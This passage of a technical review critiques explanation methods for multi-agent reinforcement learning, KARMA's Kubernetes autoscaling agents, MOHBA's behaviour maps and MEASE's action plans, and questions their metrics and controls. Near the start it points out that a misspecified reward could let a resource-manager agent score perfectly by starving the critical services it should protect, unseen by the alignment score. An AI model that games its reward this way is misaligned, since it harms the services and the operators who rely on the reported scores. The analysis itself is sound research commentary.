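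The missions also only approximate what the designers want. When capacity is short, the resource manager should protect critical services by scaling down the others, keeping at least one replica of each. However, its reward is the negative of the critical services' processor and memory use. If "use" means the load on each pod, giving these services more replicas improves the score, as intended. If it means their total consumption, giving them too few resources also improves the score. An agent could then fulfil its mission perfectly by depriving the services it should protect, and a high alignment score would not reveal this.

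The agents learn with MAPPO, an algorithm in which each agent has its own policy and a shared network, the critic, evaluates the team's situation during training. Optuna, an automated tuning tool, adjusts the training settings and role specifications to help the team converge.

### From actions to roles, and from states to goals

To find roles, the researchers compute DTW distances between the agents' action sequences and apply hierarchical clustering. They compare each pair of aligned steps by the straight-line distance between the two actions. This can be misleading because an action is a pair such as (2, 1), meaning "add one replica to service 2", and the distance treats the service number as a quantity.

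With such pairs, adding a replica to service 0, written (0, 1), is a distance of 3 from adding one to service 3, written (3, 1), but only 2 from removing a replica from service 0, written (0, −1). The arbitrary numbering of the services would therefore affect the shape of the tree. Soulé and colleagues state that they use one-hot encoding, which gives each option its own position in a vector and puts a 1 in the position of the chosen option. This would remove the effect of the numbering, but it would also make adding one replica exactly as far from adding two as from removing three. Their examples of encoded actions are plain pairs, however, so they may have used either encoding.

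With either encoding, clusters may partly reflect which services an agent manages. In the researchers' example, the bottleneck manager's role restricts it to one group of connected services. A cluster that an analyst labels "relieves bottlenecks" could form in large part because its members never act on other services.

To find missions, the researchers use k-means to cluster the trajectories of agents that performed well, based on the states visited. In each cluster, they keep the states that successful trajectories visit with a probability above a threshold. Since exact states rarely recur, this probability presumably applies to groups of similar states. An analyst then matches the states that were kept to known goals or gives them new names.

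Common states can be mistaken for goals here, like the onion shelf in the kitchen game. A cluster with short queues and healthy pods would meet almost any threshold, whatever the agents are trying to do. The researchers report no goals found with this procedure, so their experiments don't test this half of the analysis.

In a more ambitious version of the method, training starts with very few constraints. The analyst infers roles and goals from the result, imposes them in the next round of training, and repeats the process. This could reduce the need for experts who already know what the roles should be. But if a cluster in the first round is mostly noise and the analyst makes it a role, agents in the second round will have to behave that way, and the next tree will seem to confirm that the role was real. In the reported experiments, the group used four roles it had designed in advance.

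### Relations between agents

A dendrogram of individual action sequences leaves out how the agents respond to one another. KARMA adds a directed graph for this, with a node for each agent and arrows for three kinds of relation over a period of time:

- Acquaintance links agents that shared observations or reward signals during training.
- Authority runs from an agent whose decisions take priority to the agents that depend on them.
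- Communication links agents whose actions are synchronised or that share information.

In the example graph of a DDoS attack, the DDoS manager has authority over the other three agents. The bottleneck and resource managers communicate, and the failure and bottleneck managers are acquainted.

This is a good idea, but the evidence behind the arrows is weak. The defenders' actions contain no messages, so the analyst has to infer communication from timing, and two agents that notice the same surge will act at the same time without exchanging anything. Authority is also hard to infer from timing. The DDoS manager responds to a jump in traffic, while the bottleneck manager may wait for a queue to build up. If so, the DDoS manager would act first in every attack, even if neither responded to the other. All the defenders share the resilience reward, so a strict reading of the definition of acquaintance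 would link every pair.

The researchers could easily use the digital twin to stop the DDoS manager from acting, replay the attack, and see whether the other agents behave differently in ways that the change in the cluster itself doesn't explain. They do not report such a test or any measure of the graph's accuracy.

### The experiment

The test cluster ran four services in a chain on a single worker node with eight virtual processors and 32 GB of memory. Each of four scenarios had one problem (bottlenecks, a DDoS attack, pod crashes or competition for resources), and a fifth combined all four. The adversarial traffic came from Locust, a load-testing tool, and from scripts that made random choices. The researchers compared KARMA with the standard Kubernetes autoscaler and with three reinforcement-learning systems, AWARE, Gym-HPA and Rlad-core. They also trained versions of their own team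 with soft roles and with no roles. The results are averages over ten evaluation runs.

| Measure | No roles | Soft roles | Hard roles (KARMA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful requests | 87.7% | 82.0% | 90.9% |
| Latency compliance | 81.5% | 74.7% | 85.7% |
| Pending requests | 9.3% | 15.0% | 5.9% |
| Recovery time after a DDoS attack | 43.5 s | 38.8 s | 33.0 s |
| Service availability under a DDoS attack | 82.0% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
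| Reward deviation, mixed scenario | 10.7% | 9.0% | 5.3% |
| Alignment score | undefined | 85.3% | 96.2% |
| Cluster purity | 62.7% | 70.1% | 89.4% |

KARMA did best on every measure in the table and beat all the outside systems. Of these, AWARE had the highest share of successful requests, at 80.6%. But the team without roles reached 87.7%, so about seven points of KARMA's ten-point lead over AWARE do not depend on roles.

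The other three points are probably not just noise between evaluation runs, since the researchers report a standard deviation of 1.8% for the success rate in the mixed scenario. They don't report how much separately trained teams differ, or the spread for purity or alignment.

Some of the text contradicts the tables. Soulé and colleagues write that KARMA's alignment of 96.2% far exceeds the 85.3% of the team without roles, but 85.3% is the score of the team with soft roles. The team without roles has no alignment score because it had nothing to align with. They also give recovery times of 38.8 seconds for AWARE and 43.5 for Rlad-core, but these are the times of their own teams with soft roles and with no roles. The table lists 49.5 seconds for AWARE and 37.4 for Rlad-core. KARMA is still the fastest, but its lead over the nearest outside system, Rlad-core, is 4.4 seconds, while the figures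 in the text imply a lead of 5.8 seconds over AWARE.

### Why the clusters are purer with hard roles

Soulé and colleagues show a dendrogram for the team with hard roles and report four distinct clusters, one for each role. They take this as evidence that the agents' behaviour matches the assigned roles.

The agents' behaviour does match their roles, but hard constraints make other behaviour impossible. If one agent may act only on some services and another may only remove replicas, their action sequences will differ even if neither has learned anything. The purity scores fit this explanation. Soft roles, which change the reward but leave every action available, raise purity by 7.4 points. Hard roles raise it by a further 19.3 points, nearly three-quarters of the total increase.

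An untrained team would make a useful control. The researchers could give it the same hard roles, let it choose at random among the allowed actions, and cluster the recordings. Purity near 89.4% would mean that the tree mostly reflects the rules, while a much lower figure would mean that training made the agents more distinct than the rules require. A dendrogram for the team without roles would also help, because readers could compare the heights of the merges. The number of clusters shows very little by itself, since the analysts again set it by hand.

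An agent under hard constraints cannot choose a forbidden action, so its alignment score should be 100%. The missing 3.8 points presumably come from the missions, or from a definition of alignment that is stricter than obeying the rules. Without a formula, we can't tell which. The 85.3% score for soft roles is in some ways more informative, since those agents could have acted against their roles, although training gave them an incentive not to.

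The team with soft roles also shows that clearer roles do not guarantee better service. Its clusters were purer than those of the team without roles, and it followed its assigned roles fairly closely, but its completion rate was 5.7 points lower and it left more requests pending. An operator who chose between the two teams by cluster purity would have picked the one that was worse for most purposes, though it recovered faster from DDoS attacks.

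The researchers suggest that soft constraints allow exploratory actions that sometimes delay the best response. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the team without roles could explore even more and still completed more requests. The bonuses and penalties for compliance may also compete with the resilience reward. Hard constraints avoid this conflict by removing options, so an agent never has to choose between following its role and keeping the cluster healthy. The experiments don't test this explanation, but it would account for the order of the three success rates.

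The alignment score measures agreement with roles and missions that people wrote down. It does not measure whether those roles and missions serve the overall goal, and the resilience measurements are better evidence of that than the clusters are.

### Labels for a team without roles

The team without roles had no assigned roles to measure purity against, so its score of 62.7% must be based on other labels. The researchers don't explain where those labels came from, and the meaning of the score depends on it.

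The agents' identities are the simplest candidate for the labels, because the team without roles still has separate agents and each trajectory belongs to one of them. The researchers might instead have labelled each agent with the role that its counterpart held in the constrained team. If each role had one agent, both methods give the same purity score, because purity depends only on which trajectories share a label.

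Under this reading, a purity of 62.7% would mean that agents had begun to specialise without being told to, because random clusters would score lower. If four agents contributed ten trajectories each, and the forty trajectories were divided at random into four clusters of ten, purity would average about 39%. For the constrained teams, however, purity would measure only how well clustering can tell the agents apart.

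The researchers could also have labelled each trajectory with the role whose rules it fitted best. The labels and clusters would then come from the same actions, so some agreement between them would be automatic. A person who named the trajectories after seeing the tree would create a similar problem. Stanford NLP's textbook recommends labels from human judges who largely agree with one another, and for KARMA these judges would need to work without seeing the clusters.

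Labels could also come from the type of failure in each episode. High purity would then mean that the team responds differently to different failures, which is closer to what an operator would want to know. But this score would measure how behaviour varies with conditions, so it couldn't be meaningfully compared with a purity score based on roles.

### What the workload evidence consists of

The researchers use two kinds of evidence for resilience to changing workloads, and neither depends on the clustering.

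The first is reward deviation, the paper's measure of adaptability. It was 5.3% for KARMA in the mixed scenario, against 10.7% without roles. Because it is defined over training episodes, it partly measures how fast a team learns. KARMA converged after 950 episodes and the team without roles after 1,800. If the calculation covered the 2,000 episodes in the published learning curves, KARMA had 1,050 episodes after convergence to lower its deviation, and the other team had 200. The criterion for convergence also includes a low deviation in reward, so a team can only converge early if its reward is already steady. However, fewer options do not always mean less deviation. A single agent scored 11.1% both with and without hard roles, though an agent that holds all four roles at once may not be very restricted.

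Recovery after a DDoS attack is a more direct measure of what operators care about. KARMA did much better here than the standard autoscaler, recovering in 33.0 seconds compared with 80.7 and keeping 90.7% of services available compared with 65.6%.

The five scenarios include only problems for which the designers had given the team a specialist. Four scenarios each present a single problem that corresponds to one of the four roles, and the fifth combines them. Random scripts are also a fairly mild test, because they do not target weaknesses in the agents' policies.

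The dendrogram covers only the mixed scenario. A separate dendrogram for each scenario could have given some evidence of whether the agents keep to the same patterns when the problem changes.

Each policy update makes the existing tree out of date until someone repeats the clustering, which is a manual step after training. KARMA collects new recordings from the real cluster, updates the twin at regular intervals, and can then update the policies. These updates will matter most when the workload is changing. KARMA can also fall back on the standard autoscaler in unexpected states, which is a sensible precaution, but the tree then describes policies that are no longer in control.

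### Stated limits and later autoscalers

In their conclusion, Soulé and colleagues acknowledge that the twin needs to cover unexpected failures better, that training takes substantial computing power, and that the roles, missions and rewards rely on expert knowledge. They ran their experiments on a single-node cluster and mention preliminary work on larger ones. None of these limits concerns the analysis phase, although the paper gives less evidence for that phase than for performance.

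Two later systems for Kubernetes do not fill this gap. *MAS-H2* (Hamzeh and Vahdatian, 2026) uses agents with hand-written rules, so it has no learned policy to interpret. One agent sets the balance between cost and performance. Planning agents forecast demand and work out how many pods and nodes it requires, and other agents carry out the plan. A planning agent calculates the number of pods by dividing the forecast demand by the capacity of one pod, rounding up, and applying a minimum. An operator can check this calculation directly, much as with the standard rule, but the forecast is harder to check.

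Hamzeh and Vahdatian's tests cover processor load, replicas and cost under two changing workloads. On a regular pattern of peaks, the system used eight replicas and kept average processor use below 40%, while the standard autoscaler never went above three replicas and ran at over 80%. In a simulated flash sale, the standard autoscaler stayed at one replica with 35% processor use, which they describe as too little capacity. However, one replica is what the autoscaler's formula prescribes at that load, because its target is 80%. The experiments do not test whether operators understand the system's decisions.

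*Agentic-Kube* (Hamzeh, 2026) uses multi-agent reinforcement learning to decide which node should host each new pod, rather than to scale services. Three agents specialise in cost, fault tolerance and balanced use of resources, and they decide each placement by vote. Hamzeh's listed contributions concern the design and its performance, including a 53% reduction in cases where copies of the same service share a node. A log of the votes would be a natural starting point for an explanation, since it would record each agent's preference before the team acted.

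According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), most methods for explaining reinforcement learning are aimed at developers and give low-level insights into particular tasks. KARMA's dendrogram fits this description. It can show a developer that four agents act differently. An operator who wants to know why a service lost two replicas during a surge would need to see what the agent observed at the time, which the dendrogram doesn't show because it is built from actions alone.

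## Separate maps of team behaviour and individual behaviour

KARMA's dendrogram compares agents' recordings one at a time, so Soulé and colleagues needed a separate graph to show relations between agents. Three years earlier, in 2022, Omidshafiei and colleagues at Google Research had put team and agent behaviour into a single model with their Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer (MOHBA). It gives each episode one point on a map of team behaviour and one point on a separate map for each agent. MOHBA's two levels are therefore the team and its members, unlike the levels of a dendrogram, which are larger and smaller groups of the same items. If two episodes lie far apart on the team map, an analyst can look at the agents' maps to see which agents behaved differently.

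Before MOHBA, researchers studying multi-agent games mostly watched recordings, tracked statistics that experts had chosen (such as passing range in simulated football), or clustered the activity inside the agents' networks. MOHBA needs only a large set of recordings.

### From team to agent to action

A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers because nobody can record it. MOHBA has one for the team, w, and one for each agent, zᵢ. In the experiments each is a vector of four or eight numbers. The team-level vector summarises what the agents did together in an episode, and zᵢ summarises what agent i did. The model treats an episode as if it came about in three steps:

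1. Draw w from a mixture of eight Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions.
2. For each agent, draw zᵢ from a Gaussian whose centre and width depend on w.
3. At every time step, choose agent i's action with a reconstructed policy that depends on the state and on zᵢ.

The reconstructed policy is a small neural network that learns to imitate the recorded agent. It never receives the team-level vector w, so w can affect an agent's actions only through zᵢ.

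To place a real episode on the maps, MOHBA works in the opposite direction. A joint encoder network estimates w from the joint trajectory, and a local encoder network estimates each zᵢ. In the researchers' code listing, the local encoder takes only agent i's own states and actions and a tag that identifies the agent.

### The training objective

Ideally, training would find the model that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. But calculating that probability means averaging over every possible value of w and every zᵢ, which is impractical. The researchers instead maximise a variational lower bound, a quantity that is easier to estimate and cannot exceed the logarithm of the probability. Leaving out the parts that belong to the environment, the objective for a joint trajectory τ is:

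J = E[ Σ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s, zᵢ) ] − β × ( E[ Σ KL( q(zᵢ | τ) ‖ p(zᵢ | w) ) ] + KL( q(w | τ) ‖ p(w) ) )

πᵢ is the reconstructed policy, q is an encoder's estimate, and p is the distribution from step 1 or 2 of the list. E is the average over samples from the encoders. The first sum is over time steps and agents, and the second is over agents. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

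- The first term is higher when the reconstructed policies give high probability to the actions that the agents really took.
- The second term is a penalty for agent-level vectors that are hard to predict from the team-level vector. It ties the two levels together.
- The third term is a penalty for team-level vectors that fit the eight-part mixture badly. It keeps the team map orderly.

The weight β sets how much the two penalties count. When β is at least 1, J is a true lower bound. Omidshafiei and colleagues used 0.0001 and 0.01, which gives up that guarantee and puts most of the weight on imitation. The clusters overlapped more at 0.01.

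The first term does not contain w, so the model does not learn the team-level vector directly from the actions. It learns whatever team-level vector helps to predict the agent-level vectors. The team map therefore shows which individual behaviours occur together, which is useful but narrower than "cooperation" might suggest.

### What the method needs

MOHBA does not need rewards, the agents' policies or internal states, or any knowledge of the algorithm that trained them, so an analyst could apply it to another company's agents or to people.

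It does require knowing which agent took each action. In financial markets, for example, public trade records often omit the traders' identities. *K-SHAP* (Coletta, Vyetrenko and Balch, 2023) handles this case by training one network to imitate all the traders at once. It then calculates how much each market feature contributed to each predicted action and clusters these contributions with k-means. Because it clusters single decisions, it misses strategies defined by the order of actions, unless the state includes some information about earlier actions.

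MOHBA also needs examples of varied behaviour, so the researchers trained most of their teams 30 to 50 times from different random starting points and saved trajectories throughout training. They acknowledge that this takes a lot of storage and computing power, and suggest a version that could learn from a stream of episodes and discard old data. *MEASE*, a 2026 system from Singapore Management University, learns from streams using a different kind of model.

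### Two runs with similar rewards

In the first experiment, three agents start at the centre of a plane with three equally distant hills. Each agent earns reward for climbing any hill, and an episode lasts 50 steps. The researchers ran training 50 times, for 100,000 steps each, and saved a joint trajectory every 200 steps, for a total of 25,000.

Two of these runs ended with similar returns, but the agents had gone to different hills. The two runs lie apart on the team map. On the agents' maps, agent 1 is in the same place for both runs, while agents 0 and 2 are in different places. A reward curve can't show any of this because every hill gives a reward.

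The maps also group the other runs sensibly. One team-level cluster contains episodes from early in training, before the agents had settled on a hill. In a second, all three agents go to the top-left hill. In a third, agents 0 and 2 go to the bottom-left hill while agent 1 goes right. Each agent's own map has three main clusters, one for each hill.

Omidshafiei and colleagues call this a simple sanity check. It is a very easy one, because an analyst could have found the same difference by recording where each agent finished. The agents also had no reason to coordinate, since all the hills were equally good whatever the other agents did.

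### A game with three rewarded combinations

In the second experiment, coordination matters. Two agents move around a plane with two circular regions, A and B, and everything outside the circles counts as C. At each step, both agents receive the reward for their current combination of regions:

| | Agent 1 in A | Agent 1 in B | Agent 1 in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 0 in A** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 0 in B** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
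| **Agent 0 in C** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going to B earns reward only if the other agent goes to A. From 50 training runs and 20,000 trajectories, MOHBA produced two main clusters for each agent, A and B. Of the four possible combinations, only the three that earn reward, (A, A), (A, B) and (B, A), appear as main clusters in the team map.

The objective explains why the team map has clusters. Suppose that an agent's vector is a single number, centred on −2 for region A and on 2 for region B, with a variance of 1, and that the three combinations are equally common. If w carried no information, the model would predict one broad distribution for each agent, and the second term would be about 0.76 per agent, or 1.5 in total. If w has a separate cluster for each combination, it predicts both agents perfectly and the second term falls to 0. The third term then rises to the natural logarithm of 3, about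 1.1, because w must specify one cluster out of three. The sum of the two terms is therefore lower with clusters, and the difference grows as the two behaviours move further apart. A fourth cluster for (B, B) would add little because trained agents rarely produce that combination.

The researchers also used the maps to follow individual training runs. In one, the agents kept the same joint behaviour throughout. In another, the team switched back and forth between two clusters, and the individual agents' maps showed that agent 0 was consistent while agent 1 kept changing its preference.

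The reward table suggests why agent 1 switched circles. Only (A, A) and (A, B) share the same behaviour for agent 0, so agent 0 must have stayed in A. Agent 1 then earned 1 in either circle and had no incentive to prefer one. Its switching would not have shown up in the returns, apart from any steps it spent crossing between the circles. But its indifference would matter to anyone planning to replace agent 0 with an agent that prefers B. This is the paper's most convincing use of the two levels, because the team map shows a change that the agents' maps attribute to agent 1.

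### Agents that share a body

To test larger problems, Omidshafiei and colleagues used bodies from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In HalfCheetah, one agent controls the back limb of a two-legged runner and another the front limb. Each agent observes six numbers about its own three joints and sets three motor torques. The data set has 100,000 trajectories of 200 steps each, from 30 training runs.

The researchers picked three episodes from different clusters on the team map. In the first, the runner moves forward by vibrating its limbs slightly. In the second, it bounces along with its body arched up, and in the third, it stays closer to the ground with its body arched down. The second and third episodes are close together on the back limb's map but far apart on the front limb's map. This matches the video frames, where the back limb moves similarly in both episodes but the runner holds its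 front limb much closer to its head in the third.

Most of this data set shows poor running, with almost 93% of the trajectories earning less than half of the highest return observed. This is reasonable for a study of how behaviour develops, but an operator would care most about the few good runners, who take up a small part of the map.

In AntWalker, four agents each control one leg of an ant. One cluster with middling returns contained episodes in which a single agent had learned to walk reasonably well and the other three stood still. MOHBA did not explain the cluster, and the researchers learned what was in it by looking more closely at the ant's behaviour.

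### Hide-and-seek and the experts' labels

After using data from agents they had trained themselves, the researchers tested MOHBA on OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, in which two hiders and two seekers can move boxes and ramps. OpenAI had released saved policies from different stages of training, and people had labelled four of them "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". The researchers recorded 100 episodes with each policy, shuffled them and trained MOHBA on them without the labels.

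When the researchers coloured the points by label, the clusters matched the four policies well on both the team map and the agents' maps. For the seekers, "running and chasing" was clearly separate from the rest. "Fort building" and "ramp defense" looked slightly closer to each other than "ramp use" and "ramp defense" did, although "ramp use" comes between them in training. The researchers suggest that forts and ramp defence both make it hard for the seekers to find the hiders. If so, the seekers' maps partly reflect what the hiders were doing.

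This is encouraging, given that each agent's state has 100 dimensions and the starting positions were random. But the evidence consists of coloured plots, and the paper reports no cluster purity or other agreement score, which would have been easy to calculate with 100 episodes per label.

The labels also apply to whole policies, so every episode from the "fort building" policy carries that label, even if the hiders failed to build anything. Each agent gets the label too, so the maps mark seekers as "fort building" although only hiders build forts. The plots show that MOHBA can largely distinguish which saved policy produced a recording. It could do this from minor differences in movement unrelated to forts or ramps. Checking this would require people to watch the episodes and label each one.

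### How much information the team map keeps

The researchers also measured how well the team-level vector predicts facts about an episode, using a completeness score that Yeh and colleagues had developed for explaining neural networks. They applied it to the three hills as follows:

1. Run k-means on the team-level vectors and treat each cluster centre as a "concept".
2. Score each episode by the similarity of its vector to each concept.
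3. Train a small network to predict a fact about the episode from these scores alone.
4. Measure the network's accuracy on the 20% of episodes held back from training.

For the first fact, they divided episodes into five equal-sized classes by how far apart the agents finished. Accuracy was 54.27% for these classes and 60.98% for five classes of total return. If "equal-sized" means equal numbers of episodes, guessing would score 20%, so the vectors clearly contain relevant information. They also lose a good deal, since the original recording gives the agents' final distances exactly.

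Part of the error probably comes from the classes. A second score, based on Shapley values, measures how much each concept contributes to accuracy for a class. The researchers used it to find the most important concept for each class, then looked at the 20 nearest episodes. The two most spread-out classes had average distances of 2.18 and 2.36, and the agents covered all three hills in both, so confusing these classes hardly matters. The average returns by class were 361, 671, 611, 765 and 820, which puts the second and third classes in the wrong order.

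The test may also be easier than it looks. Each training run supplied 500 trajectories, saved at short intervals, so neighbouring ones are likely to be very similar. If the researchers divided the episodes at random, many held-back episodes had near-copies in the training set. Holding back whole training runs would have avoided this.

### Comparison with simpler models

Omidshafiei and colleagues compared MOHBA with two alternatives. The first is an LSTM, a recurrent network that predicts each next action and whose final internal state serves as the embedding of the episode. The second is a flat variational autoencoder (VAE), which is MOHBA without the agent level, so w feeds straight into the reconstructed policies.

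The first measure is the error in predicting actions. For the second, k-means clusters the team-level embeddings, and the measure is the average distance between a trajectory and the mean trajectory of its cluster. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Action error, hills | Action error, game | Cluster spread, hills (4 clusters) | Cluster spread, hills (16 clusters) | Cluster spread, game (16 clusters) |
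|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Flat VAE | 6.9 | 5.0 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| MOHBA | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

MOHBA predicts actions much better than the flat VAE, but the comparison is uneven. The flat VAE has to encode the behaviour of all three hill-climbers in one vector of four or eight numbers, while MOHBA's policies use one such vector per agent, or 12 to 24 numbers in total. Longer vectors improved reconstruction in the researchers' tests, so some of MOHBA's advantage may come from using more numbers rather than from the hierarchy. A flat VAE with 24 numbers would have been a fairer comparison.

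MOHBA and the flat VAE score almost the same on cluster spread, which measures the team map. The *Appendix for 'Beyond Rewards'* also reports that the flat VAE finds the same three clusters in the coordination game, while the LSTM does not. So the hierarchy doesn't noticeably improve the team map. It helps by adding a map for each agent and linking these maps to the team's.

An analyst might get even that benefit with less effort by training one flat model on joint trajectories and another on individual ones, then highlighting the same episodes on every map. MOHBA's second term should make the levels correspond more neatly than separate models would, but the paper does not test this.

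### What the model assumes

MOHBA assumes that the agents choose their actions independently, given the state and their own vectors. The researchers defend the related assumption that w acts only through zᵢ on the grounds that many teams train with shared information but act on local information. Under these assumptions, a team-level cluster shows which behaviours occur together, but not whether the agents respond to one another.

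A pursuit game shows why the difference matters. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) trained three pursuers to catch a faster evader. In one version, the pursuers could not see each other and learned fixed roles, each closing in from the same angle every time. In another, they could see each other and adjusted their positions during the chase. The fixed-role team would probably form the tidier cluster on a map, but it failed at evader speeds well below the maximum the other team could handle, which was twice the pursuers' own speed. Grupen measured the difference by calculating how much information one agent's action gives about another's next action, a measure MOHBA lacks. The team that could see each other reached 0.375 bits per step, while no comparison team exceeded 0.15.

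Omidshafiei and colleagues also set the number of mixture components to eight in every experiment, although three agents with three hills can settle into 27 combinations. The map can still contain more than eight clusters, because several can share a component, and the coordination game produced only three. They varied the length of the vectors and the weight β without reporting a test of the number of components. In HalfCheetah, longer vectors tended to produce more team-level clusters. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two methods for single agents that estimate the number of clusters from the data. In that paper's experiments, k-means recovered the known behaviours perfectly in three simulated bodies, but only when it was given the correct number of clusters.

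For most of the findings, people picked out the clusters by eye. The researchers used distances in the full latent space to find neighbouring episodes, then drew the maps with PCA. PCA can make two separate clusters overlap if they differ in a direction the map leaves out. Small differences in position on the map, such as the one between the hide-and-seek policies, are therefore weak evidence without the original distances.

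For changing workloads, the most important assumption is that one vector can describe an agent's behaviour over a whole episode. Suppose a cloud service is quiet for half an episode and then gets a surge of requests. An agent that handles the quiet half well and the surge badly gets a single point on its map. The encoder can represent this decline as a distinct behaviour, but an analyst can't tell from that point when the decline happened or what caused it.

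Shorter segments would help. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (2024) follows a single agent driving a car up a hill and finds that one episode can pass through several clusters. One cluster, containing the moments when the agent switches direction, led the researchers to suspect that the policy had not learned that part of the task correctly. *Relax, it doesn't matter how you get there* (2023) analyses behaviour, including that of mice in groups of three, at several timescales. Its method predicts the distribution of an animal's future movements instead of their exact order, and scores well on labels for whole sequences and single video frames.

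### Work since 2022

Later researchers have mostly approached the same questions with different models. The closest work is *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with MOHBA. Its policies first estimate concepts a person would recognise, such as a teammate's orientation, and then choose actions based on those estimates. An analyst can overwrite one estimate and see how far performance drops.

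Grupen's thesis applies this method to a game of capture the flag. One agent's performance suffered only when the analyst altered its estimates of the attacking opponent and of its own flag, which identified it as a defender. This is stronger evidence of a role than the agent's position on a map, because it shows what the agent relies on. However, the developer has to build the policy this way from the start, so the method can't be used on recordings of someone else's agents. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ge, Zhu and Chen, 2025) uses similar concepts to divide credit for the team's reward among its members.

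Like MOHBA, *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to do without rewards. It measures how agents influence their teammates' decisions, which MOHBA does not, but it needs access to the policies.

*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) also uses vectors for individual agents, in this case simulated drivers. Each vector contains the weights that a driver places on factors such as safety, speed and staying within the rules of the map. These numbers have a known meaning from the start, whereas an analyst has to watch episodes to find out what a position on one of MOHBA's maps means. However, someone must list the relevant motives in advance, and the vector will misdescribe a driver who cares about something else.

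Scale is still a problem. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* describes methods that summarise long-term behaviour as too computationally expensive for anything beyond small, single-agent environments. MOHBA does handle multiple agents, but its largest teams had four, and an analyst could hardly compare fifty separate maps by eye.

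## Summaries that can be run in place of the policy

*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026), from Singapore Management University, introduces Multi-agent Episodic Action Sequence Explanation, a method that produces a short list of a team's actions in time order. An analyst can't read what a team did, or when, from a point on one of MOHBA's maps. Wai, Geng and colleagues also tested the method by having agents follow the list instead of their policy, which the earlier systems don't allow.

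MEASE stores recordings in a network with three layers. The first layer receives events, each containing the time and the actions of all agents at that time step. The second layer stores categories of events, and the third stores categories of whole episodes. To produce a plan, the software reads one episode category from the network and shortens it.

### Matching an event to a category

The network belongs to a family of clustering methods called adaptive resonance theory (ART), which began as a theory of how brains learn new patterns without losing old ones. MEASE represents each action by a one-hot code and each time by a number t between 0 and 1, stored as the pair (t, 1 − t). A new event then goes through four steps:

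1. The network ranks the stored categories by their similarity to the event.
2. For the top category, it calculates a match. It takes the smaller of the event's value and the category's value at each position, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the event's values.
3. If the match reaches a threshold called the vigilance, the event joins the category, and the category's values adjust to it.
4. If not, the network tries the next category. An event that fails everywhere starts a new one.

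If events are coded by time alone, an event at 0.5 has the code (0.5, 0.5) and a category at 0.3 has the code (0.3, 0.7). The smaller values in each position are 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to a match of 0.8. The event joins the category if the vigilance is 0.75, but starts a new category if it is 0.9.

Higher vigilance produces more and narrower categories. *Deep ARTMAP* (2025) presents this as a way to control the level of detail without setting the number of clusters. However, Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch (2019), in *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications*, point out that the analyst must choose the vigilance instead, which is also difficult.

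They also list dependence on the order of the inputs as an open problem. Suppose a category stretches to cover all its members, the vigilance is 0.75, and the inputs are events at times 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, in that order. The first two share a category, but adding the third would lower the match to 0.6, so it starts a new one. In the opposite order, 0.5 and 0.3 share a category and 0.1 starts a new one. *Distributed dual vigilance fuzzy adaptive resonance theory learns online, retrieves arbitrarily-shaped clusters* (2019) describes a variant designed to reduce this problem.

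Wai and colleagues set the vigilance for events to 1, so only identical events share a category. The second layer therefore only removes duplicates, and all clustering beyond that happens in the third layer.

### Keeping events in order

When an event occurs, the activation of its category rises to 1. At every step, the network multiplies all activations by 1 − τ, where τ is the decay rate. If τ is 0.1, three events in a row end with activations of about 0.73, 0.81 and 0.9, and sorting them from lowest to highest recovers their order. Each event includes its time, so the same event cannot occur twice in an episode and overwrite its earlier activation.

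The list of activations represents the episode. The network compares it with a stored episode using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists are proportional and 0 when they have no events in common. The vigilance for episodes is only 0.25, so in the three-event example, an episode that shares just the last event (similarity 0.41) or just the first (0.27) could join the category.

Late events therefore count more than early ones, and the imbalance grows with the length of the episode. If τ is 0.1, an event 22 steps before the end has about a tenth of the last event's activation. This seems poorly suited to battles that depend on the opening moves. The paper does not give the value of τ, so the imbalance in the experiments could be much smaller or larger.

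The network also stores whether each episode was a win or a loss, which can help separate wins from losses. When an episode joins a category, the category's values move part of the way towards it. A stored episode is therefore a blend of the episodes in its category, like a k-means centre, and can combine events that never occurred in the same game.

### From a stored episode to a plan

The software divides the stored episode into equal time intervals and averages the events in each. If an agent moves up in two steps out of three and up-right in the other, the average is two-thirds "up" and one-third "up-right", so "up" is its dominant action. (The printed formula also gives some weight to events outside the interval, but the text describes an average of the events inside it.)

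Next, the software keeps only the actions that at least M agents take in an interval. Finally, it merges identical consecutive entries.

The table shows six real steps from a task called Balance, in which three agents hold up a platform and carry a ball to a target. Each step is its own interval, to make the effect of M easier to see.

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Kept if M = 1 | Kept if M = 2 | Kept if M = 3 |
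|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up-right | up-left | up-left | up-right, up-left | up-left | nothing |
| 2 | up | up-left | up-left | up, up-left | up-left | nothing |
| 3 | up | up-left | up-left | up, up-left | up-left | nothing |
| 4 | up | up-left | up-left | up, up-left | up-left | nothing |
| 5 | up-right | up-left | up-left | up-right, up-left | up-left | nothing |
| 6 | up-left | up-left | up-left | up-left | up-left | up-left |

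After merging, M = 1 leaves four entries. M = 2 leaves one entry, "up-left for six steps", and discards five of the 18 actions, all five from agent 1. M = 3 discards 15 actions and leaves only step 6.

A high M therefore keeps what agents do in unison and discards any division of labour. In Balance, agent 1's different pushes may keep the platform level. The effect would be worse for a team like KARMA's, where each agent has its own role. If the four agents always scaled different services, the plan would be empty at M = 2.

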